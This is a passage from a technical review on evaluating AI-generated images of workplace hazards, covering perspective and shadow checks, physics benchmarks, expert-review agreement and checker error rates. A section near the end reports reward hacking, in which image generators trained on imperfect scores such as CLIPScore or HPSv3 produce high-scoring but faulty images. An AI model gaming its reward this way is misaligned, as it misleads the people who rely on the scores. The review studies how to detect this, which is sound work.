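$$\frac{H}{H_{\text{camera}}} = \frac{y_{\text{feet}} - y_{\text{head}}}{y_{\text{feet}} - y_{\text{horizon}}}$$

For example, an image might have its horizon at y = 400, a nearby worker with feet at y = 900 and head at y = 475, and a more distant worker with feet at 700 and head at 340. The ratios of each worker's height in pixels to the distance from their feet to the horizon are 425/500 = 0.85 and 360/300 = 1.2. If the nearby worker is 1.70 metres tall, the distant one is 2.40 metres. A viewer could easily miss this because the distant worker still takes up fewer pixels than the nearby one.

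Esfahani and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sarkar and colleagues, which found that generated images can break the rules of perspective and shadow even when they look realistic. The tests are harder to apply to a warehouse because rows of ceiling lamps cast several soft shadows for each object. There is then no single meeting point, and a program must first match each shadow to the right object. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a scene is physically possible, because an object with correct perspective and a correct shadow can still be floating.

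### The hovering strap

Suppose the strap hovers three centimetres above the floor. If the walkway is two metres wide and covers 400 pixels where the strap crosses it, one centimetre is two pixels. A lamp directly overhead casts the shadow straight down, so the strap appears about six pixels above its shadow in an image 1,000 pixels high. After CLIP shrinks the image to 224 pixels, the gap is little more than one pixel.

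The table shows how the checks would probably deal with this image.

| Check | Does it catch the hovering strap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | No | The image matches the prompt, and the gap almost vanishes |
| Questions taken from the prompt | Rarely | Most readers would accept "lies across" |
| Boxes and masks | No | The strap still spans the walkway in the image |
| Rules about parts | No | They test where parts are in the picture, and contact is left out |
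| Shadow lines | No | A hovering strap casts a perfectly lawful shadow |
| "Is there a visible defect?" | It depends on the VLM | The models differ enormously, and this defect is small |
| "Is there a gap between the strap and its shadow?", asked about a crop | Quite possibly | The question names the evidence and the crop enlarges it |

If the generator draws no shadow, the image doesn't determine the strap's height. The same pixels could show a strap lying flat on the floor slightly farther from the camera, and a flat strap casts hardly any shadow. No checker could then call the image wrong with much confidence.

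A gap between the strap and the floor can be realistic. Plastic strapping is springy, and a real piece often arches off the floor between two points of contact, which makes it easier to catch a foot on. The required question should therefore be whether the strap touches the floor anywhere, because requiring contact along its whole length would reject some of the best examples of the hazard.

The strap that merges with the worker's boot should be easier to catch, because merged parts are among the defects that Zhang and colleagues collected. The natural check would be to ask about a crop around each boot.

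### How often image models break physics

A researcher can do less checking if the generator makes fewer physical errors. PhyBench (2024) was an early attempt to measure these errors, using 700 prompts that cover 31 physical scenarios. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *OmniPhys* that PhyBench reports results only for broad areas such as mechanics, so it can't show which physical law a model gets wrong.

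OmniPhys has 1,551 prompts that describe a situation without giving the outcome. For example, a prompt may place an iron block in a container of water, and the generator has to infer that the block sinks. For each prompt, a language model writes yes/no questions and matching statements about the correct outcome, and a VLM checks four images against them. An image counts as correct only if it passes every question and every statement.

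| Image model | Share of images that pass |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 34% |
| Wan2.6, with expanded prompts | 27% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 22% |
| Wan2.6 | 21% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 11% |

These figures are only as reliable as the VLM that judged the images. It agreed with the majority of three trained annotators on 80% of 200 images from FLUX.1-dev. Only 11% of that model's images pass the benchmark. If the annotators passed a similar share, a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with them on nearly 90%. The annotators were unanimous on only 66% of the images, so some of the disagreement comes from unclear cases.

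OmniPhys also covers only part of what a hazard image must get right. Its topics include buoyancy, melting, reflection and leverage, but not merged bodies, grip or relative size. Leverage is the most relevant topic for a tipping shelf or an overreaching worker, and all the models did badly on it. Scores are even lower on harder tests. In Hu and colleagues' GenOlympiad, no image model working from the original prompts passed more than 13.8% of the physical-consistency tasks.

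Writing the expected physical outcome into the prompt helps. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o reason out this outcome and add it to the prompt, FLUX.1-dev's pass rate rose from 11% to about 21%. A further round of optimising the instructions added less than two percentage points. For the strap, the prompt would state that it rests on the concrete and that the worker's boots are still a step away from it. This detail is easy to add, and the prompt-based questions can then cover it too.

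### When a real danger looks like an error

A checker that expects ordinary scenes can reject a picture of a real danger. *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* (Tan, Ming and colleagues, 2025) includes an unintended example. In a picture of a person with two large pipes resting on one shoulder and no hand on them, its GPT-4o-based system gave the arrangement 15 out of 100 for realism, partly because the pipes would roll off. A safety trainer could use the same picture for that very reason, to show how not to carry pipes.

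The system also proposed about eight anomalies per image in pictures that Tan and colleagues had selected for looking realistic, and nearly six remained after human screening. A project that accepted only images without anomalies would reject almost all of them. Tan and colleagues didn't run the system on real photographs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. They also tested VLMs against the screened annotations, and GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the newer GPT-5. GPT-4o had proposed the annotations, so the comparison probably favors models that flag similar anomalies to GPT-4o.

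Image generators can have the same bias towards the usual. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* with 1,092 scenarios, each in three versions. The first version follows real-world laws, the second changes a law and describes what the result looks like, and the third changes the law but leaves the generator to work out the result. A VLM scored the images from 0 to 1.

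| Image model | Real law | Changed law, result described | Changed law, result left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Every model did worse when the result went against what normally happens, even when that result was spelled out. The scoring exaggerates the drop for weaker models, because a changed-law image scores zero if the model failed the ordinary version of the scene. The VLM's scores also agreed less closely with people's scores on the changed-law images than overall.

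Hazards are physically possible, though, so a second test by Lei and colleagues is a closer comparison. They asked ten open models for images of 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together, and of matching pairs that often do. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.90 on the rare ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.97 and 0.86. A generator may well show the strap back on its shelf or add a hand to steady the pipes, but these results suggest it will do so in a minority of images.

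Rewording the prompt may reduce the problem slightly. Lei and colleagues replaced the names of key objects and attributes with descriptions, which weakens the link between a word and its usual picture. All ten models improved by 0.01 to 0.09. A researcher whose straps keep coming out coiled could describe them as "a long flat band of yellow plastic".

The two biases reinforce each other. The generator makes fewer images of the rarer arrangements, and a checker with a similar bias rejects more of them, so the remaining images show the hazard mainly in its most common arrangements.

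To avoid missing other errors, the checker can exempt only the object whose behaviour is the hazard, and only from the question it is meant to fail. If a box is supposed to be falling from a shelf, the checker should skip whether the box is supported, but still check whether it merges with anything, whether its size is right, and whether there is a shelf it could have fallen from. It should apply every question to everything else in the scene.

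Running the checker on real photographs of accidents is also useful, because every physical error it reports there is a false alarm. The photographs should show the same kinds of hazard as the generated images, since a checker that accepts real spills may still reject real overturned vehicles. A small set of photographs leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. If a checker accepted all 13 of the real hazard photographs that Chakraborty and colleagues collected, its true false-alarm rate on such pictures could still be as high as about 20%.

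## Expert review, and testing a checker against it

Testing a checker on real photographs reveals its false alarms, but not how many faulty generated images it accepts. Measuring that requires comparing the checker's results on generated images with labels from people who know the hazard. In their study of highway accidents, Neece and colleagues applied both CLIP and expert review to the same images.

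### Seventy-five highway accidents

Neece and colleagues drew 75 reports at random from 1,198 OSHA records on highway, street and bridge construction. For each report, Google's Gemini 3 Pro made two single images of the accident and two sequences of four images, for a total of 750 images. Each sequence starts with the empty road, adds the workers, highlights the one at risk and ends with the accident.

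The first test was whether CLIP could match the 300 accident images to the right reports. The cosine similarity averaged 0.243 for matching pairs and 0.178 for mismatched pairs. Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, was 1.48, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. If both sets of similarities follow bell curves, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. For 47% of the reports, CLIP ranked one of the report's own four images first, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

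CLIP did well, but the task was fairly easy because, as in the test of the VQA Graph Score, the mismatched images usually differed from the right ones in many ways.

Three construction professionals and three civil engineering students then reviewed the images. They answered yes or no to a checklist of possible faults, judged whether each image was acceptable for teaching, and rated from 1 to 5 how realistic it was and how well it matched the report. The table gives the checklist results for the single images. Percentages are shares of ratings, not images. The middle three columns group the ratings by overall verdict and show how often each fault was marked.

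| Checklist item | Passed | Faults in "fully acceptable" ratings | Faults in "minor issues" ratings | Faults in "major issues" ratings | Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermarks or stray text | 94.9% | 1.9% | 6.1% | 11.1% | 0.59 |
| Hazard matches the report | 62.3% | 0.6% | 57.9% | 93.7% | 0.34 |
| Realistic work zone | 79.3% | 7.0% | 31.6% | 34.9% | 0.22 |
| Physically plausible | 87.7% | 2.5% | 23.7% | 15.9% | 0.25 |

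Reviewers judged the hazard wrong in 38% of ratings, yet their average rating for how well the image matched the report was 4.07 out of 5. Images with the right hazard could, for example, have averaged about 4.7 and the others 3, which would give roughly that average. A person's overall rating, like a prompt-alignment score, can be high even when the hazard is wrong.

Of the ratings that rejected an image for major issues, 93.7% marked its hazard as inaccurate. So did more than half of the "minor issues" ratings, which made up 34.1% of all ratings and counted as acceptable. About a quarter of the ratings that accepted an image for teaching had therefore marked its hazard as inaccurate. The overall acceptance rate of 81.1% is a poor guide to how many images would be correctly labeled in a detector's training set. Some of the mismatches would be harmless there, since an image can get a detail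 of the accident wrong and still deserve the label "struck by a vehicle".

In one report, two vehicles collide and one of them hits a worker in a ditch. In the first image, the collision is on the left, but the car about to hit the worker comes from the right. Every reviewer rejected this image. The second image, made from the same prompt, shows one of the colliding cars veering off just before it hits the worker. Both images contain the cars, the collision and the worker, so a list of objects wouldn't distinguish them.

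Neece and colleagues don't report any image-by-image correlation between CLIP similarity and the expert ratings. Their results show that CLIP similarity can distinguish one accident from another and that experts found many hazards inaccurate, but they don't show whether the inaccurate images got lower CLIP scores.

The experts often disagreed too. Fleiss's kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, P_o, with the rate expected by chance, P_e:

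$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

The kappa of 0.34 means that two reviewers of the same image agreed about 69% of the time. They would have agreed 53% of the time by chance, given that 62.3% of ratings were passes. Two of the six reviewers did about 84% of the evaluations, so the results largely reflect their standards.

A second attempt often produced a usable image. Reviewers rejected both single images in 7.8% of paired assessments. If the two images failed independently, the figure would be about 3.6%, so some accidents are evidently harder to generate correctly than others. The sequences had a lower acceptance rate, 61.0%, partly because errors in early images carried through to later ones.

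### Questions that reviewers can agree on

Human evaluation of generated images used to be poorly documented. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers. Only 20 included a human evaluation, only four of those gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

Otani and colleagues also compared two questionnaires on the same 200 images, one with general labels and one that described each answer more precisely. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for rating scales. For ratings of how well each image matched its text, the precise wording raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.26. Using only crowdworkers with a strong record raised it to 0.44, which is still low if images are kept or rejected based on a single rating.

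Agreement between reviewers depends on the kind of answer they give as well as the wording of the question. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026), six people with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning looked for visual faults in images from 30 prompts. Alpha was 0.39 when they rated each image from 1 to 5, and 0.82 when they painted over the faulty areas and the score was the share of the image they had marked.

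The study also reports that serious disagreements fell from 62% of images to none, but that result was almost guaranteed. A disagreement counted as serious only if the areas two people marked differed by at least 40% of the picture. In the study's later comparison of four generators, people marked less than 1% of the picture on average. The rise in alpha is better evidence, although its 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.89. For hazard images, the marks themselves are more useful than the area they cover, since a strap that merges with a boot may occupy very few pixels and still disqualify the image.

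Reference photographs help when reviewers aren't sure what something should look like. For prompts that named landmarks, artistic styles or specific products and characters, the reviewers answered "unsure" 63% of the time. With three reference pictures beside the image, that fell to 2.5%. Photographs of a correctly fitted harness or machine guard would probably help hazard reviewers in the same way.

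Eldesokey and colleagues recommend yes/no questions for spatial relations, though they didn't test the alternatives. The highway reviewers also answered a yes/no question about the hazard, but their agreement was only fair. That question covered the whole accident, so one reviewer could fail an image for a detail that another overlooked. Narrower questions make this less likely. For the strap scene, reviewers could answer the required questions already written for the VLM, one at a time.

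Reviewers should answer without seeing the checker's verdict, which might influence them. A few control questions with obvious answers can identify people who aren't paying attention. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a study of generated driving scenes, discarded 800 of 5,300 responses because participants had failed such questions.

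### How many reviewers and how many prompts

How many prompts and ratings a review needs depends on its purpose. When Otani and colleagues compared four generators by average rating, using a small set of prompts could easily reverse the ranking. They write in one place that more than 100 prompts are needed, and in another that more than 500 are. With few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than real photographs on how well the picture matched the caption.

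Eldesokey and colleagues found that 20 prompts per skill were too few for stable agreement figures and 30 were enough. They also report that agreement settled with four or five reviewers. The reviewer result is weaker evidence because they had only six reviewers, so any five of them make up most of the full panel.

These figures are about comparing generators or methods of review. Deciding whether one particular image is correct is a different problem, and the main question there is how often the group's verdict is wrong. Suppose each reviewer is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three is then right with probability

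$$0.85^3 + 3\times 0.85^2\times 0.15 \approx 0.94$$

The reviewers' mistakes won't be fully independent. If all three misunderstand a rule about trench supports, a majority vote won't correct the error, so at least one reviewer should know the hazard well. It takes less work to have two people label every image and a third settle the disagreements. At the agreement rate in the highway study, the third person would review about three images in ten.

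### Building the test images

A checker needs testing on images like those it will check, with the same kinds of hazard, the same generator and similar backgrounds. Good results on images of cats and bicycles are only weak evidence that it will work on images of straps in warehouses.

The test must also contain images that differ in one thing at a time. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test, T2IScoreScore. It has 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 images arranged in a graph. The first group of images matches the prompt, and each step away from it adds one error. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one group lacks the fruit, another has a shirt of the wrong colour, and a third has both errors.

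This arrangement doesn't require anyone to judge whether missing fruit is worse than a blue shirt, which is a matter of opinion. An image with both faults is worse than one with either alone, so a sound score should fall along each path through the graph.

Saxon and colleagues collected the images in three ways. They wrote prompts that deliberately contained errors and generated images from them, grouped similar stock photographs, and generated many images from one correct prompt before labelling the errors. The last method is slower but more realistic. Across all the scores they tested, the average ordering result was 70% for deliberate errors and 56% for naturally occurring ones. A test made only of deliberate errors would therefore probably overstate how well the checker performs.

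A hazard project can combine two of these methods. An image editor can move the strap from the walkway to a shelf without changing anything else, which gives a pair of images that differ in one relation. Editing can leave traces that a checker might pick up, so the test should also include errors the generator made itself. When the researcher divides the images into one set for choosing thresholds and another for the final test, all versions of a scene should go in the same set. Otherwise the final test will contain scenes that have already influenced the threshold.

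For each kind of error, the results should include at least the miss rate, which is the share of faulty images the checker accepts, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good images it rejects. Overall accuracy combines the two, and it also changes with the share of faulty images in the test.

### From error rates to accepted images

Suppose 38% of generated images are faulty, in line with the hazard ratings in the highway study, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both good and faulty images. Out of 1,000 images, it accepts 558 of the 620 good ones and 38 of the 380 faulty ones. Of the 596 accepted images, 6.4% are faulty.

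In general, if q is the share of generated images that are faulty, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{faulty share of accepted images} = \frac{q\,m}{q\,m+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

With a better generator that makes only 10% faulty images, the same checker would leave a final set in which about 1.2% of images are faulty. For a hazard that the generator draws wrongly 80% of the time, that share would be about 31%. To estimate the quality of the final set, the researcher therefore needs to know how often the generator fails as well as how accurate the checker is.

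The 10% miss rate can also conceal a serious weakness. The table divides the 380 faulty images into three invented groups.

| Kind of error | Faulty images | Accepted by mistake | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strap | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Strap in the wrong place | 140 | 14 | 10% |
| Strap hovers or merges with a boot | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| All | 380 | 38 | 10% |

The checker misses more than half of the physical errors, and these misses account for 22 of the 38 faulty images it accepts. This is not visible in the average because most of the faulty images have no strap, which is easy to catch.

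Measuring each miss rate takes a fair number of labelled images. If a checker catches all 20 hovering straps in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. With 100 faulty images and 10 misses, the estimate is 10%, give or take about six percentage points. Evaluators usually need to generate extra examples of rare errors, since a random sample won't contain enough.

Once the checker is in use, a person should inspect a random sample of the images it accepts. If the true share of faulty images is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. The largest value of p that still gives this a 5% chance satisfies

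$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a reviewer finds no faults in 100 accepted images, up to about 3% of the set could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 images with no faults. The median rating in Otani and colleagues' main study took 18 seconds. At that rate, 300 images would take an hour and a half, though a careful hazard review would be slower.

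The bound applies only to the population sampled. Three hundred clean images from a set with 27 kinds of hazard include about 11 of each, which is far too few to establish a low error rate for any one kind. The bound also holds only if the reviewer notices every fault. The project needs to repeat the test when it changes its generator, because both the share of images with errors and the kinds of error will change, as benchmark drift in GenEval showed.

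### Elaborate scores and simple ones

A checker that asks a VLM twenty questions doesn't always beat a single cosine similarity. Saxon and colleagues used their error graphs to compare CLIPScore with TIFA, the Davidsonian method and several others. They measured ordering, the rank correlation between the score and the number of errors, and separation, the distance between the scores of neighbouring groups.

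| Score | Ordering, all images | Ordering, naturally occurring errors | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| TIFA with InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 71.6 | 85.0 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Davidsonian method with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 |

The best question-based method orders the images somewhat better than CLIPScore, but its lead is small on naturally occurring errors, and it needs roughly a million times as much computation. CLIPScore beats every question-based method on separation.

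There is some reason to doubt that second result. Separation is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of two groups of images that score below it. The groups are small, averaging 3.4 images per prompt at each level of correctness. With three images in each group, random scores would average 57% separation. Scores based on a few yes/no questions often give several images the same value, which lowers their separation, while CLIPScore almost never produces ties. Separation also ignores direction, so a score that rated every faulty image above every correct one would get 100%.

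The ordering measure has the opposite bias. As Saxon and colleagues point out, it penalises a score for giving different values to images with the same number of errors, which CLIPScore nearly always does. Question-based methods probably had a modest advantage with the VLMs of 2023. Current VLMs are much better at relations, so that advantage may well be larger now.

In 2025, Kasaei and colleagues calculated how closely automatic scores correlate with human ratings. On an object's position in the picture, TIFA (0.31) and the Davidsonian method (0.33) both trailed CLIPScore (0.37), while on colour TIFA was far ahead, at 0.68. A researcher who chose TIFA for its results on colour would have picked a worse checker than CLIPScore for misplaced straps. They also found that the question-based scores cluster near 1, which makes it hard to choose between two images that both score well.

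CLIPScore takes very little compute, so it makes sense to include it in every test as a baseline. A checker that needs far more compute isn't worth using if it can't beat CLIPScore on pairs where only the strap's position differs.

### When the score chooses the images

A checker's measured error rates no longer apply once a researcher uses its score to choose or improve the images.

Suppose a generator can't draw a strap across a walkway, so every image is faulty, and the checker gives a near-perfect score to 2% of faulty images. If the researcher generates 100 images and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that this image has a near-perfect score is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

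A generator trained on a score learns to produce whatever the score rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the result reward hacking, which it defines as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the real goal until performance on the real goal gets worse.

One example is LAFITE, an early generator that used CLIP during training. Otani and colleagues compared its images with other images for the same 1,000 captions.

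| Images | CLIPScore | People's rating of the match, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 0.82 | 3.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.78 | 4.35 |
| Real photographs | 0.76 | 4.78 |

CLIPScore ranks LAFITE, Stable Diffusion and the photographs in the reverse of the human order. Training on CLIP explains LAFITE's high score, but it doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion also scores higher than the photographs, since its developers didn't optimise it for CLIPScore.

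Newer scores have the same weakness. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator trained on HPSv3, a recent version of the Human Preference Score. When the prompt asked for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added an unrequested person, and the image still scored high. Scoring individual requirements separately exposed the fault. In an image meant to show a ladder hazard, an unrequested person could be a colleague holding the ladder steady, which would remove the danger.

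Some methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and adjust only the random noise from which an image starts, until the score is high enough. *MIRA* (2025) found reward hacking in these methods too, and linked it to images drifting away from what the generator would produce without the adjustment. To counter this, it penalises the drift.

A second judge can reveal reward hacking if it measures something different from the first. *GDRO* (2026) examined generators trained with Flow-GRPO, a method that rewards high-scoring images. People found that images from a generator trained to render text had declined in quality and matched the prompt less well. A second score, UnifiedReward, also fell as reward hacking increased. But for a generator trained on GenEval, the part of UnifiedReward that measures prompt alignment rose with reward hacking, so the study left it out and kept the parts that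 measure coherence and style.

The second judge also needs questions that cover the error. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained image generators using a VLM critic that rewrites the prompt after a failed image. In one experiment, they told the critic to add a warm sunset to every rewrite. After training with two existing methods, between 82% and 99.6% of images showed a sunset, up from under 3%. One of those methods still raised Qwen-Image's Soft-TIFA score from 31.8 to 37.6, because none of the questions asked about lighting. The researchers measured how often sunsets appeared by asking a VLM from another model family a separate question about them.

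Critics pick up such habits without instruction. The ordinary critic in that study added unrequested settings or lighting in 59–74% of its rewrites. If a critic for hazard images tended to add warning signs, a generator trained on its rewrites might learn to draw them everywhere, and only a question about signs would reveal the problem.

A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two judges each miss 10% of the 380 faulty images in the earlier example, both will miss about four images when their mistakes are independent, but 38 when they miss the same images. Using a different VLM makes independence more likely, but many VLMs learn from similar data, so the overlap is worth measuring. The researcher can run the second judge on the labelled faulty images that the first one missed and count how many it catches.

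The judge used for the final measurement should not also be used to choose the images. If a project keeps only images that pass both judges, it has used both for selection, so a person has to do the final check.

### Testing images by using them

The most direct test of a training set is whether a detector trained on it works on real photographs. Few studies of generated construction images report this test. Neece and colleagues review several studies and conclude that synthetic images perform competitively with real ones, but they describe only one detector as trained on synthetic images and tested on real photographs. Xiong and Tang (2021) trained it to find dust on construction sites, using 3,860 images with computer-rendered dust, and it reached an F1 score of 0.93 on 1,015 photographs.

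That result is encouraging for dust, but the dust came from a game engine rather than a text-to-image model. A dust cloud is also recognisable by its appearance, whereas a strap is dangerous only because of where it lies. Kim and Yi's detector, which was trained on text-to-image output, covered many more hazards, but the review doesn't say that its 64% came from real photographs.

The review also cites a comparison by Neece and Fascetti (2026), in which three AI models recognised hazards about equally well in computer-rendered and real images. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the study didn't establish a difference, but this doesn't show that there is none.

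A researcher can test whether a checker improves a training set by training one detector on images that passed the checker and another on the same number of unfiltered images, then testing both on real photographs. If the two do equally well, the checker isn't worth using. The photographs need to include safe scenes with the same objects, such as coiled straps on shelves, because otherwise a detector that flags every strap would get a perfect score.

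The results should also be separated by hazard. Suppose the test contains 450 photographs of spills and 50 of straps across walkways, and the detector finds 95% of the spills but only 40% of the straps. It finds 89.5% of the hazards overall, but misses too many straps to be relied on for detecting them.

When images are used to test a model rather than train it, the main question is whether the failures they reveal are real. Baresi and colleagues faced this question with lane-keeping systems for cars. They took pictures from a driving simulator and used image generators to change the weather, season or surroundings, while the road was supposed to stay the same. Their checker finds the road in the original and altered pictures and accepts the altered one if the two road shapes are similar enough.

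Participants looked at 108 pairs of pictures and judged whether the road was the same in both. At least two thirds of them agreed on 87 of the pairs.

| | People judged the road the same | People judged it different |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Checker rejected | 16 | 20 |

The study reports that the checker wrongly accepted 3% of the images, which is 3 out of all 87 pairs, including the ones it rejected. For someone using the accepted images, the relevant error rate is 3 out of the 51 accepted, or about 6%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The checker also missed 3 of the 23 invalid images, or 13%, and rejected a quarter of the valid ones. Leaving out the 21 pairs on which people disagreed probably makes all these figures look better, since those were presumably the hard cases.

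The altered scenes revealed 600 failures in four driving systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions did. Of the three ways of altering the pictures, the one that exposed the most failures also produced the pictures that people found least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may mislead a driving system even when the road is correct. Some of the 600 failures may be reactions to pictures that no car would meet on a road, and their checker can't identify which ones because it compares only road shapes. Running the same systems on real recordings from similar weather and places would show how many of the failures also happen on real images.
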